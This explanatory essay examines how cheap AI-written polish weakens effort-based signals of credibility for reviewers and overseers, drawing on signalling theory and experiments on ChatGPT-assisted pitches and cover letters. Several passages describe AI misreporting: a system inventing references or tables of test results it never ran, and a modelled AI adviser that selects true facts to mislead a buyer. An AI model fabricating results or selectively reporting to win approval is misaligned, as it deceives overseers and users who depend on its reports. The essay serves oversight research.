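# When Polished Writing Is Free: How Reviewers and Overseers of AI Can Judge Credibility

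## What effort-based signals are and why reviewers relied on them

Effort-based signals are visible features of a piece of work, such as polished prose or a full list of references, that people trust because they used to take effort or skill to produce. Editors, employers and teachers have long used them to decide what deserves a careful reading. AI systems now produce the same features with almost no effort, both in text they write for people and in their own reports. Evaluators, meaning anyone who must judge work they did not do, therefore have to find out which of these signals are still informative and what can replace the rest.

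An overseer is an evaluator who judges the output or conduct of an AI system. Suppose an overseer asks an AI system why a bank's fraud detector has started to miss cases. The system returns a report of forty pages of fluent prose with sixty references, and the overseer has three hours to decide whether the bank should act on it. That allows four and a half minutes a page if she opens none of the references, or three minutes a reference if she reads none of the text. The sixty may include fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, and unsupported citations, where the source is real but does not say what the report cites it for. The verification cost of a claim is the time, skill and perhaps money needed to check it, and three hours is not enough time to check every claim in forty pages.

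A reviewer can take in a text's fluency, length, formatting, technical vocabulary and citations within minutes, but these presentation features are separate from whether the content is right. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI systems that carry out research, describes the central failure of AI writing as "unsupported persuasion", meaning grammatical, well-built text that looks properly cited but has too little evidence to support it.

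### Effort, ability and truth

An overseer who finds a report impressive has probably answered three questions as if they were one: whether the author worked hard, whether the author is able, and whether the claim is true. The answers can differ, since a gifted mathematician can spend a year on a flawed proof and a careless writer can copy down a true result.

Recruiters infer applicants' character and ability partly from their spelling. In April 2020, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (*Costly mistakes*, 2023) asked 445 recruiters in Flanders to judge three invented résumés each, varying the number of spelling errors along with hobbies, student jobs and other details. Five errors lowered the stated chance of an interview by 18.5 percentage points, and two errors lowered it by 7.3. The recruiters also rated each applicant's character and abilities, and those ratings accounted for about half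 of the penalty. Lower perceived mental ability explained 32.2% of it, lower perceived conscientiousness 12.1% and weaker perceived interpersonal skills 9.0%. So the recruiters took misspellings partly as a sign of little effort, but more as a sign of little ability. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (2022) describes earlier research on online messages in which readers likewise attributed errors to either a lack of motivation or a lack of intelligence. Because the recruiters were stating intentions about fictitious people, the penalty in real hiring may be larger or smaller.

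Moving from a judgment about the person to a judgment about the claim takes a further inference. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a layperson who must choose between two rival experts and cannot check much of what they assert from personal knowledge. He argues that the layperson can still use the way each expert argues to infer which has more expertise, and then infer that the one with more expertise has a higher probability of being right. For example, Goldman thought that if one speaker answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. He was much warier of speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have a "stylistic polish" that is no true indicator of expertise. He also cited the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they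 do in adversarial courts.

When the author is an AI system, the question about effort changes from how carefully it wrote to whether it did the work. The overseer at the bank needs to know whether the system ran the tests that its report describes, and a tidy table of results is poor evidence that it did.

### Why the shortcut was reasonable

Evaluators had good reason to judge work by its surface, most obviously because checking the substance took so much time. In January 2008 several people asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a preprint claiming a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, a famous open problem about deciding whether two networks have the same structure. He replied that if he read all such papers he would have no time for anything else. Three commenters on his blog wrote that the paper looked good, but it had a bug, and its author retracted the claim. Two years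 later Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P≠NP, roughly that some problems with easily checked solutions can't be solved quickly. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson thanked the researchers who had studied the paper and worked out "in a matter of days" why it failed, which meant that a single manuscript had taken days of expert time.

The 2008 episode led Aaronson to ask how a reader can decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution is worth reading. He answered with a list, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. The first sign is that the authors do not use TeX, the standard typesetting software in mathematics. Aaronson estimated, half in jest and without data, that this test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, and he named the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Lov Grover among its few false positives. People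 who had learned TeX had usually spent time among mathematicians, and that experience made their proofs more likely to be good, though TeX itself does not improve a proof.

Other signs on the list require some knowledge of the subject to recognize. One is an argument that would also prove something false, such as that an easy problem is hard. Another is a conflict with a known impossibility result that the authors never mention. Aaronson's tenth sign, which he called the slipperiest and often the decisive one, is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He cautioned that a paper may fail some of the tests and still be right, or pass all ten and still be wrong. He used the signs to decide which papers to leave unread rather than which to believe.

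Bad writing and bad thinking tended to go together. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, for *Proof by intimidation*, that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research delegated to AI agents, makes a similar point about manuscripts in general. A rough draft used to give reviewers some idea of how much effort had gone into the research, and polish at least suggested that the author had spent time on the presentation. Reviewers lose both clues when every manuscript looks equally professional.

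Reviewers could rely on these signals because they took effort to produce. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, give the example of a handwritten apology, which is more convincing than a text message because it takes longer and is harder to fake. But high effort alone is not enough. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* argues that a signal stays reliable only if it is harder for fakers to produce than for honest people. Economists call this condition differential cost and have built formal models around it. Clean prose met the condition fairly well as long as muddled authors had to work much harder to produce it than clear-headed ones.

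The evaluator's own effort matters too. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) argue that people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, mainly to reduce the effort of judging. Sterkens and colleagues cite an estimate that employers skim a résumé for about 45 seconds, which is long enough to notice a spelling mistake but not to find out whether the applicant is good at the job.

### Shortcuts that were already weak

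Psychologists had doubts about some of these habits well before AI could write. The best-known experiments on effort come from Kruger and colleagues (2004), who named the "effort heuristic", the tendency to rate something more highly because it took longer to make. They told readers that a poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on a poem. Those told 18 hours liked the poem better and thought it worth more money. In a second experiment, people compared two paintings and tended to prefer whichever one they were told had taken 26 hours rather than 4. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did. In a third experiment, people judged medieval armour from a photograph, and the blacksmith's supposed labour influenced them more when the photograph was blurred. This last result matters most for reviewing because it suggests that evaluators rely on effort when they cannot see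 quality well.

Later evidence is less consistent. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. They found support for the painting result but not for the poem result, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists the overall outcome as mixed. The heuristic also depends on what people believe makes art good. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some people to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, and this changed what they concluded from the artist's hours. Kruger's participants were told how long the work had taken, but a reviewer has to guess it from the polish, and so can misjudge the effort as well as the quality.

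Even real effort can fail to show in the product. In an experiment from *Work More, Then Feel More* (2014), people who had to put more effort into an advertising slogan rated their own slogans higher than a low-effort group rated theirs (4.84 versus 3.95). Twenty-four independent judges, using a seven-point scale, rated the two sets 2.54 and 2.48, a difference well within chance. With only 35 slogans, the experiment could have missed a small improvement, but the high-effort group still overestimated how much their extra work had improved their slogans.

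Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes something in. People prefer clear pictures to blurry ones, and familiar faces or words to new ones, apparently because easy processing feels pleasant and they attribute that feeling to the object. Readers may favor smooth prose for the same reason, though liking a picture is quite different from believing a long report.

People are also impressed by what they cannot follow, so fluency cannot be the only thing that impresses them. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his colleagues there were too much in awe of mathematics. To test this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a sentence to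 one of the abstracts, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence made no sense in either abstract. On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average.

The effect differed by field of training. The equation made no detectable difference to ratings from graduates in mathematics, science and technology (−1.3 points), but it raised ratings by 6.6 points among graduates in the humanities and social sciences and by 13.9 among those in other fields, such as education. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson did not vary anyone's training, so something else about scientists could explain the difference. The participants were also online workers paid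 fifty cents for about five minutes' work, unlike journal reviewers. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who treats technical vocabulary as a sign of quality, because the equation misled people without scientific or technical training, who most needed a shortcut.

### The likelihood ratio

All these shortcuts were imperfect, and an imperfect signal can still be worth using. Its worth depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a feature appears in good work than in bad work. To use it, the evaluator takes the odds that a piece of work is good, before looking at the feature, and multiplies them by the ratio:

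odds after seeing the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of good reports and 20% of bad ones are polished, and that the overseer starts with a prior of 25%, so she expects one report in four to be good. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Her prior odds are 1 to 3, and polish raises them to 4 to 3, so the probability that the report is good rises from 25% to 57%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 400 reports, 100 are good and 300 are bad. Of these, 80 good reports and 60 bad ones are polished, so 80 of the 140 polished reports are good.

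If AI then polishes nearly everything, so that 95% of good reports and 90% of bad ones are polished, the ratio of those shares falls to about 1.06. Among the same 400 reports, 95 good ones and 270 bad ones are now polished, so a polished report has a 26% chance of being good. That is one percentage point higher than the overseer's estimate before she looked at the polish. At a ratio of exactly 1, she would learn nothing from it. More good reports are polished than before, and the signal has failed only because the share of bad reports that are polished has risen to nearly the same level.

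An overseer could reject unpolished reports without reading them, a rule of the same kind as Aaronson's TeX test. Under the old shares, this removed 260 of her 400 reports, or 65%, and only 20 of those were good. Under the new shares, it removes only 35, of which 5 are good. An unpolished report is still less likely to be good (14%, against the prior of 25%), but the rule now saves her much less reading.

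Looking at several features together recovers little of the loss when a single request to an AI system produces the prose, the tables and all sixty references, because the second and third features add very little to the first. If polish and a full reference list each had a likelihood ratio of 4 and occurred independently, their combined ratio would be 16, enough to raise the 25% prior to 84%. But they were never fully independent, since an author who took care over prose usually took care over references as well.

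An evaluator who does not notice that the shares have changed will keep using the old ratio of 4 and put a polished report at 57%, when the right figure is 26%. Zhu and Molnar found a similar lag in an online experiment in which 647 people read emails in imagined situations and gave their impressions of the sender. Readers who heard nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as favourably as readers who knew that a person had written the message, although 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Telling readers that AI might have written the email did not fully correct their impressions, which stayed more favourable than the researchers thought warranted.

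## Signalling theory: when cheaper writing stops carrying information

Whether weak authors polish their work as often as strong ones do depends on how much money, time and effort polishing takes for each group, and on what each group gains from it. Economists study that choice with signalling theory, which began as a theory of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) compared hiring a worker to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer learns how productive the worker is only some time later. Until then, she must judge by what she can see. Spence divided these visible characteristics into signals, such as education, which applicants can change by spending money or time or enduring mental strain, and indices, such as age, which they cannot change.

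### Spence's example

In Spence's example, a weak worker is worth 1 to the employer and a strong worker is worth 2. Both can acquire education, but it doesn't make them more productive. Acquiring y units of education costs a weak worker y and a strong worker only y/2. The employer believes that anyone who has reached a threshold, y*, is strong, so she pays those people 2 and everyone else 1.

Nobody then has a reason to choose any amount other than 0 or y*, since anything in between costs something and earns nothing extra. A weak worker who stays at 0 keeps 1, and one who goes to the threshold keeps 2 − y*. He stays at 0 if

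1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.

A strong worker who goes to the threshold keeps 2 − y*/2, so she goes if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly. At 1.5, a weak worker who imitated a strong one would keep 0.5 instead of 1, while a strong worker keeps 1.25. The employer later learns how productive her recruits are, finds that she was right, and keeps her beliefs. Spence defined an equilibrium as a set of beliefs that this feedback does not change. Economists call the outcome separating when strong and weak senders send different signals, and pooling when they send the same one.

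The same market can settle into pooling, where everyone sends the same signal. Suppose half the workers are weak, the threshold is 0.4, and the employer pays the average value of 1.5 to anyone who reaches it and 1 to anyone who does not. Even a weak worker gains by reaching it, because he keeps 1.1 instead of 1. Everyone therefore acquires 0.4 units, and the employer can't tell weak workers from strong ones, but any worker who stopped would be worse off. Spence concluded that a job can have stable entry requirements that serve no function. Some of the formatting rules that authors follow may be like this.

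Separation can also leave both weak and strong workers worse off than if nobody signalled. If nobody signalled and half the workers were weak, everyone would earn 1.5. Under separation, weak workers earn 1, and strong workers keep between 1 and 1.5 after the cost of signalling. The failure of a signal therefore hurts evaluators but may not hurt the people who had to send it.

### Three ways for a signal to get cheaper

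Suppose a writing tool cuts both groups' costs to a tenth, so that y units now cost y/10 and y/20. The same two inequalities then put the threshold between 10 and 20. At a threshold of 15, a strong sender's cost is 0.75, the same as it was at 1.5 before the tool. The signal is ten times larger but carries the same information. Reference lists could inflate in the same way, with sixty references conveying what six used to convey.

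This works only if the evaluator notices. If she keeps the old threshold of 1.5, a weak sender can reach it for 0.15, so everyone does, and she pays 2 for people who are worth 1.5 on average. An employer will discover this within months, but a journal editor may find out much later, or never, whether a paper was right.

Suppose instead that the tool helps weak senders more, until a signal of y costs both groups y/20. Weak senders then stay out only if the threshold is above 20, but strong senders take part only if it is below 20, so no threshold separates the groups. In general, if a unit costs weak senders a₁ and strong senders a₂, separation needs a threshold between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂, and that range shrinks as a₁ and a₂ converge. At costs of y/18 and y/20, for example, a threshold of 19 would still separate the groups, but an evaluator who set it at 17 or 21 would get pooling.

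Another weakness of polish is that, unlike education in Spence's example, it has a ceiling. A page cannot have fewer than zero errors. Suppose polish stops at y = 2. Under the original costs this did not matter, because the separating thresholds lay between 1 and 2. After a tenfold fall in costs they lie between 10 and 20, which no author can reach. Reaching the ceiling now costs a weak author 0.2 and a strong one 0.1, so both find it worthwhile. The cost is still half as much for strong authors, but the evaluator learns nothing from polish. With a ceiling of 2, separation ends once costs fall by half.

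Spence reached a similar result for signals available only in certain amounts. If workers can buy one unit or three but nothing in between, one unit is too little to deter less able workers, and three are too expensive for more able ones. So a difference in costs is necessary for a signal to work but not sufficient, because senders also need enough levels of the signal to choose from in the range where the difference matters.

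### When AI makes the evaluator more accurate

In Spence's example the evaluator sees the signal exactly, and each group has a single cost. Real pitches are noisier, and AI helps some people far more than others. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, build both facts into a model of someone who writes a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business plan, and someone who reads it. The quality of the pitch is

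s = a + e_n + G·e_g + ε

where a is the writer's effort, e_n is the writer's expertise, e_g is the boost that this particular writer gets from AI, and ε is noise. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it is not. The reader knows which of these is the case, but she does not know how much AI helped any one writer. She cares only about expertise, and she rewards the writer in proportion to her estimate of it.

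Effort turns out to tell her nothing. Every writer gains the same reward from a slightly better pitch and pays the same price for extra effort, so they all choose the same amount, and the reader can subtract it. She is left with a mixture of expertise, boost and noise. Her average squared error in judging expertise is

loss = (1 − ρ²)σ_n²

where σ_n² is the variance of expertise among writers and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the pitch. That correlation depends on the variance of the boost (σ_g²), the variance of the noise (σ_ε²) and the covariance between expertise and boost (σ_ng), which is positive when AI helps experts more and negative when it helps novices more:

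ρ² = (σ_n² + G·σ_ng)² / [σ_n² × (σ_n² + 2G·σ_ng + G·σ_g² + σ_ε²)]

In one illustration, Cowgill and colleagues use σ_n² = σ_ε² = 1 and σ_g² = 2. With these values, a reader who ignored every pitch would have a loss of 1.

| Situation | ρ² | Reader's loss | Variance of pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| AI, covariance −1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| AI, covariance −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 3.0 |
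| AI, covariance 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| AI, covariance 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.2 |
| AI, covariance +1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 6.0 |

At a covariance of 0, the boost from AI is unrelated to expertise and only adds noise. At −1, the boost falls by an average of one point for each extra point of expertise, so experts' pitches look no better than novices'.

At +1 the opposite happens. Each extra point of expertise brings an extra point of boost, so expertise counts double in the pitch, and its contribution to the variance rises from 1 to 4. The part of the boost unrelated to expertise has a variance of 1, which raises the total noise only from 1 to 2. Expertise now accounts for two-thirds of the variance in what the reader sees, up from half. AI can improve screening in this way because some of the help it gives depends on what the writer already knows, which makes the help itself evidence of knowledge.

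With these variances, AI improves accuracy once the covariance between expertise and boost exceeds about 0.62, a correlation of 0.44. In principle, accuracy could also improve at a very negative covariance, where experts' pitches would be so much worse than novices' that the reader could recognize experts by their bad writing. That would require a covariance below −1.62, but these variances rule out anything below −1.41. Cowgill and colleagues also doubt that this case occurs in practice.

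A strongly positive covariance is more plausible. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes an informal test by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos. Abram, who had no training in art, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated the results blind. Both improved with DALL·E, but the artist, who could ask for particular techniques and refer to art history, improved much more. A comparison of two people can do little more than illustrate the possibility. In the paper's own experiment with ChatGPT, the covariance was slightly negative overall but positive for writers from non-English-speaking countries.

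The last column of the table bears on the common complaint that AI makes all writing sound the same. When AI makes writing more alike by raising novices to the level of experts, readers do learn less from it. But they also learn less at a covariance of 0, where the pitches vary twice as much as they did without AI. An editor therefore can't conclude from the diversity of this year's submissions that they are easier to judge.

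The model also shows how much worse a reader's estimates are if she keeps judging pitches as she did before AI. Without AI, her best estimate of expertise moves by half a point for each point of pitch quality. With AI and a covariance of 0, it should move by a quarter of a point. If she keeps using a half, her loss is 1.00 rather than 0.75, even if she correctly allows for the average boost. Her loss would also be 1.00 if she ignored the pitches.

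In the model, writers' effort is proportional to the weight the evaluator gives the pitch, so when that weight falls from a half to a quarter, they put in half as much effort. The average pitch still gets better as long as the average boost is large enough. The evaluator then receives better-looking pitches, but writers have put less effort into them and she can learn less from them.

Cowgill and colleagues assume that the reader wants expertise that exists without AI. An employer whose staff will use AI every day may want people who are good at using it, so the boost from AI is part of what she is hiring for. A journal reviewer or an overseer needs to know whether the work is sound rather than whether the author is an expert. The arithmetic still applies if e_n stands for soundness. AI would then help the reviewer or overseer only if it improved the look of sound work by clearly more than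 that of unsound work, and there is no obvious reason why a tool that fixes the prose of whatever it receives would do that.

### Costly signals and proofs of knowledge

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, extend this reasoning from job applicants to apologies, technical interviews and emails to strangers. They define a "mental proof" as a visible act that certifies something invisible about the performer's mind, such as a skill or an intention. Mental proofs are needed when people could gain by lying and neither reputation nor punishment keeps them honest. In their account, these proofs work by costly signalling, proof of knowledge, or both.

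In Spence's case, a costly signal takes some senders more effort than others, but a costly signal can also be informative when the effort is equal and the benefits differ. Suppose a letter tailored to one company takes any applicant an evening's work, or 3 units of effort. An applicant who badly wants the job thinks the chance is worth 5 units, and one who is applying everywhere thinks it is worth 2. Only the keen applicant writes the letter, so the letter is evidence of keenness. If AI cuts the effort to 1 unit, both write it. The keen applicant can't stand out by writing the same letter ten times, so an equal fall in effort for everyone is enough to stop the letter from distinguishing the two.

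*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives an example of this type in which making writing easier harms the writer. A professor writes a letter of recommendation for a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical, and the professor knows which. Writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4, while writing a weak one doesn't change it. The professor gains 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if the employer hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

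In the equilibrium where letters matter, the professor writes strong letters for every strong student and for half of the typical ones. Since half of all students are strong, a student with a strong letter has a two-in-three chance of being strong. At those odds, the employer's expected gain from hiring equals her expected loss, so she is willing to hire only some of the students with strong letters, and she hires two-thirds of them. That rate makes the professor indifferent about writing strong letters for typical students, since 6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0. The professor's expected gain is 10 × 2/3 − 4 = 8/3 for each strong student, which averages to 4/3 across all students.

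Now AI cuts the cost of a strong letter from 4 to 1. If the employer kept hiring at the old rate, the professor would write strong letters for every student. To prevent that, the employer has to cut the rate to one in six, where 6 × 1/6 − 1 = 0. The professor's average gain drops from 4/3 to 1/3. A strong student's chance of a job drops from two-thirds to one-sixth, and the employer is no better off. The professor would gain from a credible promise to write without AI, but cannot make one.

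Strong students get strong letters twice as often as typical students do at either cost, so the likelihood ratio is still 2 and the letter is as informative as before. The harm comes from the employer acting on the letters less often. With the same payoffs, a more costly letter would help everyone except typical students. At a cost of 7, the professor would never write one for a typical student, the employer could hire every student who had one, and the professor's average gain would rise to 1.5.

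A proof of knowledge depends on what a person can do rather than on how much effort or money they spend. The idea comes from cryptography, where Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff studied in 1985 how one party can convince another that it knows something. Under Wojtowicz and DeDeo's two conditions, a person who has the knowledge can always pass, and a person who lacks it will almost certainly fail. For example, someone who has solved a hard problem can also solve others that depend on it, so success on those is evidence of the original solution. Questioning makes knowledge far easier to prove, because an examiner can pick a few questions on the spot, as in an oral examination, while a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance.

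AI weakens proofs of knowledge because it lets people give an answer without having the knowledge. Mentioning an obscure fact in a technical interview used to show that an applicant was familiar with the field, but now the applicant may have got the fact from a language model a moment earlier. An answer can still be evidence of knowledge if the evaluator asks for something that no general-purpose assistant could supply. For example, the overseer at the bank could choose ten transactions that the report does not mention, ask the AI system how the fraud detector scored them, and compare the answers with the detector's own output. Correct answers would show that the system can run the detector, but not that it had done so before she asked.

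Many ordinary acts are both costly signals and proofs of knowledge. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that a good apology must show both that the offender understands what went wrong, which is a proof of knowledge, and that he cared enough to think it through, which is a costly signal. They also expect the decline of mental proof to most hurt people who have no other evidence to offer. A student from a country without a working system of accreditation could once win a professor's attention with one thoughtful email, whereas a student at a famous university never depended on such an email.

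### Honesty without waste

If AI ruins signals by making them easy to produce, a well-known idea in biology, the handicap principle, seems to support making them hard to produce again, but Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that the idea is mistaken and biologists should abandon it. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals such as the peacock's train are honest because they are a burden to produce. A model published by Alan Grafen in 1990 persuaded most of the field that Zahavi was right. Penn and Számadó read the model as showing instead that signals are honest when each further increase in display burdens a low-quality male more than a high-quality male. High-quality males in that model use their resources efficiently, without waste.

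Spence's example also shows that honesty depends on what a faker would have to pay, not on what the honest sender pays. If education cost strong workers nothing, any threshold above 1 would still separate the groups, because a weak worker would still have to pay more than 1 to gain 1. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version, in which an honest signal can be free or even benefit its sender.

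*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) provides some experimental support. In the experiment, 196 students in Budapest played a game in which a sender of high or low quality chose one of two symbols, and a receiver then decided whether to give the sender a resource. Senders earned 1,200 forints for getting the resource, and receivers earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Senders signalled honestly 71% of the time when one symbol cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality senders an extra 200. They did so 56% of the time when that symbol cost both types an extra 1,500, and 49% of the time when the two symbols cost the same.

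The researchers also varied the price of the honest symbol for high-quality senders, from a charge of 100 forints to a bonus of 100, but this made no significant difference. That part of the test was fairly weak, since 100 forints is small compared with a prize of 1,200. Although a difference in costs made senders much more honest, receivers still made the right choice only 58% of the time under the best conditions, when guessing would give 50%.

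Some signals are honest because nobody can fake them. Biologists call a display an index when a physical constraint ties it to the quality it shows. Spence used the word a little differently, for any visible characteristic that people cannot alter, and he included service and police records because nobody can change the past. He added that a characteristic can become an index in practice if changing it would not be worthwhile for anyone. For an overseer, a log of the commands that an AI system ran would be an index if the system could not edit it. Punishment can also keep signals honest, and if it deters fakers, it burdens honest senders very little.

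Messages can be informative even when they take no effort to write. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can carry information when sender and receiver want similar things. A colleague who writes that a meeting has moved to Tuesday is believable because she would gain nothing by lying. Using AI to write the message wouldn't make it less believable, because the effort of writing was never the reason to believe her.

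Where interests conflict, a claim can still be credible if the receiver can check it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) discusses sellers who try to influence buyers with verifiable information, such as an audited financial statement. The central argument comes from papers that Sanford Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose research papers are worth 1, 2 or 3 in equal numbers, and each author can either release data that prove the paper's value or withhold them. If everyone withheld the data, readers would value every paper at 2, so an author whose paper is worth 3 would release them. The remaining papers would then average 1.5, so an author whose paper is worth 2 would also release the data. Readers can therefore conclude that a paper without data is worth 1.

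Nobody in this account wastes effort, and the account still holds when prose is easy to produce, because a false claim fails the check no matter how little work went into writing it. But it assumes that readers can check claims with almost no time or effort, know that the author has the data, and think the worst of an author who says nothing. The overseer at the bank does not meet the first condition. For her, a claim that she could check in principle but has no time to check is close to cheap talk from someone whose interests she does not know.

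### When the author is an AI system

A reviewer who checks every statement can still be misled by a careful selection of true ones. Immorlica and colleagues model an AI adviser whose reward depends on the conversation, not on what happens afterwards. A human consultant may want a client's project to succeed because it would look good on a résumé, but the AI adviser in the model has no such stake.

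In their example, a buyer can choose a safe product worth 0 or a risky one with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The risky product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. The adviser knows both features but can report only one, and may not lie. It is rewarded for how much its advice appears, at the time, to improve the buyer's prospects, so it reports a good feature whenever there is one, which is in three cases out of four. A trusting buyer assumes the other feature is still equally likely to be good or bad, values the product at 0.5 and buys it. But both features are good in only one of those three cases, so the product's true average value is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0. A buyer who understands how the adviser chooses what to report therefore gains nothing from the advice, even though it is true. The researchers suggest that rewarding the adviser only after the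 buyer has experienced the results of the decision might avoid the problem.

An AI author also differs from the human senders in these models. In Spence's model, strong workers can produce the signal more easily than weak ones, and in the model of Cowgill and colleagues, expertise directly improves the pitch. A language model needs roughly the same computation to write a smooth paragraph whether the paragraph is true or false. Under Spence's model, no required level of polish can then separate true paragraphs from false ones. Overseers also can no longer judge a whole report by the style of a sample, because the same system can write a sound page and an invented one in the same voice.

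Producing the results behind the report does take resources, but an honest author uses more of them than a dishonest one, which is the opposite of what a reliable signal requires. Running the bank's tests takes computing time, while making up a table of results takes almost none. Human researchers are also tempted to invent data, but they risk their careers if they do. An AI system faces a comparable risk only if its developer or user creates one, for example by penalizing invented results during training.

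It is a simplification, though, to assume that a system puts equal effort into right and wrong answers. Some systems may hedge more, or reason for longer, when they are about to be wrong. Any such habit would have a likelihood ratio different from 1, so an overseer could use it to judge whether an answer is right. She would have to measure it for each system and again after each update, because no difference in the effort required for right and wrong answers would keep the habit stable.

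## Experiments on how evaluators judge AI-assisted letters, pitches and reviews

In Cowgill and colleagues' model, AI can make an evaluator's judgments more or less accurate, depending on whether it improves experts' or novices' pitches more. To find out which happens in practice, they ran an experiment with ChatGPT in the spring and summer of 2023.

### Telling experts from novices

The 343 writers came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. About half wrote as job applicants and had worked in either data science or management consulting, but not both. The rest were entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education. Everyone wrote one pitch for the field they knew and one for the field they didn't, and could then use ChatGPT to rewrite both. This gave the researchers four pitches from each writer, and they knew which came from an expert.

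Another 801 people with experience hiring or investing in these fields made 6,440 evaluations of the pitches. For each pitch, they estimated the chance that the writer had worked in the field, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The researchers told them which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

ChatGPT raised the average rating of a pitch from 2.83 to 2.91 on a five-point scale and made the ratings more alike. But evaluators' average estimate of the share of writers who were experts was 45% with or without ChatGPT. They discounted the extra polish, as a well-informed reader should, but still lost information. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that screening errors rose by 4–9%.

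An estimate in the top band is treated as 90%, the middle of that band, so it counts as 10 points from the truth if the writer was an expert.

| Distance from the truth | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 22.2% | 18.9% |
| 30 points | 21.4% | 22.5% |
| 50 points | 20.3% | 21.9% |
| 70 points | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| 90 points | 17.2% | 15.8% |

ChatGPT mostly made evaluators less sure of themselves. With it, they were nearly right less often but also badly wrong slightly less often, so their average squared error barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference well within chance. The 4–9% comes from two other measures, the logarithm of the squared error, which gives more weight to the loss of nearly perfect estimates, and how uncertain the evaluators' own estimates were.

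The evaluators had little accuracy to lose, since answering 50% every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, lower than either group's. Across all the pitches, they put the chance of expertise above 60% for 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the novices', a likelihood ratio of only 1.15.

Evaluators seem to have noticed that the pitches had become less useful. The researchers asked evaluators how much they would pay, up to $100, for stronger evidence (a background check on an applicant or market research on a business idea). They offered $2.10 to $2.40 more per pitch, or about 6–9%, when the writer had used ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey about hiring, the most popular alternative to a written pitch was an interview.

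ChatGPT's effect on accuracy reversed for writers from countries where English is not a main language, such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea. On the logarithmic measure, ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by nearly a fifth for writers from English-speaking countries and lowered them by about a sixth for the others. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with weak English still know their field's English terms and can use them to steer ChatGPT, while novices with weak English cannot. Experts from these countries did change their pitches more than novices did when they had ChatGPT. The reversal is less clear for evaluators' uncertainty, where the difference between the two groups of writers could be due to chance.

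The experiment's design and age limit how far its numbers apply today. Every writer first drafted each pitch by hand, so even the assisted pitches started from what the writer knew. A current model could give a novice far more of an expert's reasoning than ChatGPT could in 2023, or do far more with an expert's instructions, so the effect may now be larger or even reversed.

### Cover letters to real companies

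*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real application than that experiment, in which nobody was applying for a real job. In spring 2024, the researchers had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. In the Netherlands, 80% of companies use such letters to screen applicants, according to an article by the same economists (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues (2026), in *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker*).

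The students had an hour to write their letters. A randomly chosen group got a short lesson in writing prompts and could use ChatGPT 3.5, the best free version at the time. The researchers blocked it for the others. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing that ChatGPT was involved. They could ask to meet promising applicants, and the three best letters won prizes of up to €500.

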